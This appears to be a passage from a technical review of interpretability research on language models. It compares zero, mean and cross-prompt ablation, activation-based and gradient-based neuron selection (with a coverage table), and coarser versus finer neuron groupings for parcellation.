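Researchers have often seen an ablation do less damage than expected, apparently because later components compensate for it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this can happen without active repair, because some components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model and oppose it less when its signal is weaker. In both cases, the change in the prediction understates the component's direct contribution.

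### The choice of ablation

Shilov and colleagues set activations to zero, which can give later layers an unnatural input. Han and colleagues warn that replacing activations with their average values can do the same.

Replacing activations with zeros rather than averages may make little difference in Llama models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed units important for grammar and compared the drops in accuracy under the two methods. The drops had a correlation of at least 0.988 for Llama and four other models, whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 for GPT-2.

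Using values from another prompt can change the outcome much more. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a case in which this method and zero ablation give completely different results for the same neurons. The 10.3% coverage figure therefore applies to zero ablation, and another method might give a different figure.

### Activation or attribution

The comparison most relevant to parcellation is in an appendix to the study by Shilov and colleagues. They repeated their search on one million prompts with eight ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer, and kept every later step the same. They then ordered the groups to cover new prompts as quickly as possible. The table shows the share of about 850,000 test prompts covered by the first 10,000 groups.

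| How the neurons were chosen | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
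| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Choosing neurons by activation alone covered less than a third as many prompts as choosing them by the best score. Standardising the activations did not help, so differences in the neurons' usual range of activation do not explain the poor result. Accounting for the length of each neuron's output vector, which determines how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, did not help either. These scores evidently did poorly because they did not measure whether a neuron's output would affect the particular prediction.

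This result agrees with what Lange and colleagues found in small networks that classify digits, where neurons that responded to similar inputs often had different effects on the output. It is also the most direct evidence so far that the pattern extends to a large language model.

The comparison with shuffled groups isn't a fair test of grouping by activation, though activation looks even worse in it. The shuffled groups randomly rearrange neurons from attribution-based groups that had already passed on at least one prompt. These neurons were therefore known to affect predictions, and a single important neuron can sometimes be enough for a group to pass. To test whether co-activation groups neurons better than chance, the researchers would need to shuffle the activation-based groups and test those.

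The three tests also favour gradients, because they measure how the next-token prediction changes when activations are set to zero, and activation times gradient estimates nearly the same quantity. A group of neurons could be a real module and still fail if it stores information for use several tokens later, or if it does its work before the last token of the prompt. Deng and colleagues found co-active groups of SAE features whose removal changed a model's answers in predictable ways, so co-activation can lead to groups with real effects when researchers choose among them afterwards.

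Most importantly for parcellation, none of the eight methods used a full correlation graph, because the search kept only five neurons per layer on each prompt. A correlation graph over all tokens would include the links that the search missed, but also many more irrelevant neurons, so it could do better or worse.

### Would coarser groups have helped?

The study did not use connected components either, but it ran a similar test by varying the resolution. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 values of γ, the resolution setting of the Constant Potts Model, from 0.25 (the coarsest) to 2,048. The six values in the main experiments, which ranged from 32 to 1,024, gave a coverage of 10.28%. Adding γ = 16 raised this only to 10.33%, and all 14 values together covered 10.37%. Selecting the values on the training prompts alone gave the same six.

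With ten million prompts, the six values correspond to average phi coefficients between about 0.01 and 0.32. Some of the useful groups therefore had links that were, on average, far weaker than the 0.9 correlation Deng and colleagues required.

The coarsest settings added almost nothing, but this doesn't show that large groups have no function, because the researchers discarded any group with more than 128 neurons. At γ = 0.25, the best division leaves every connected component of up to eleven neurons whole, since no link is weaker than 8. These small components added almost no coverage, either because there were few of them or because finer settings had already found the same neurons. A cutoff of 8 is so low that most of the graph probably belonged to one giant component. Parcellation would need much higher thresholds, and the sweep didn't test components at those.
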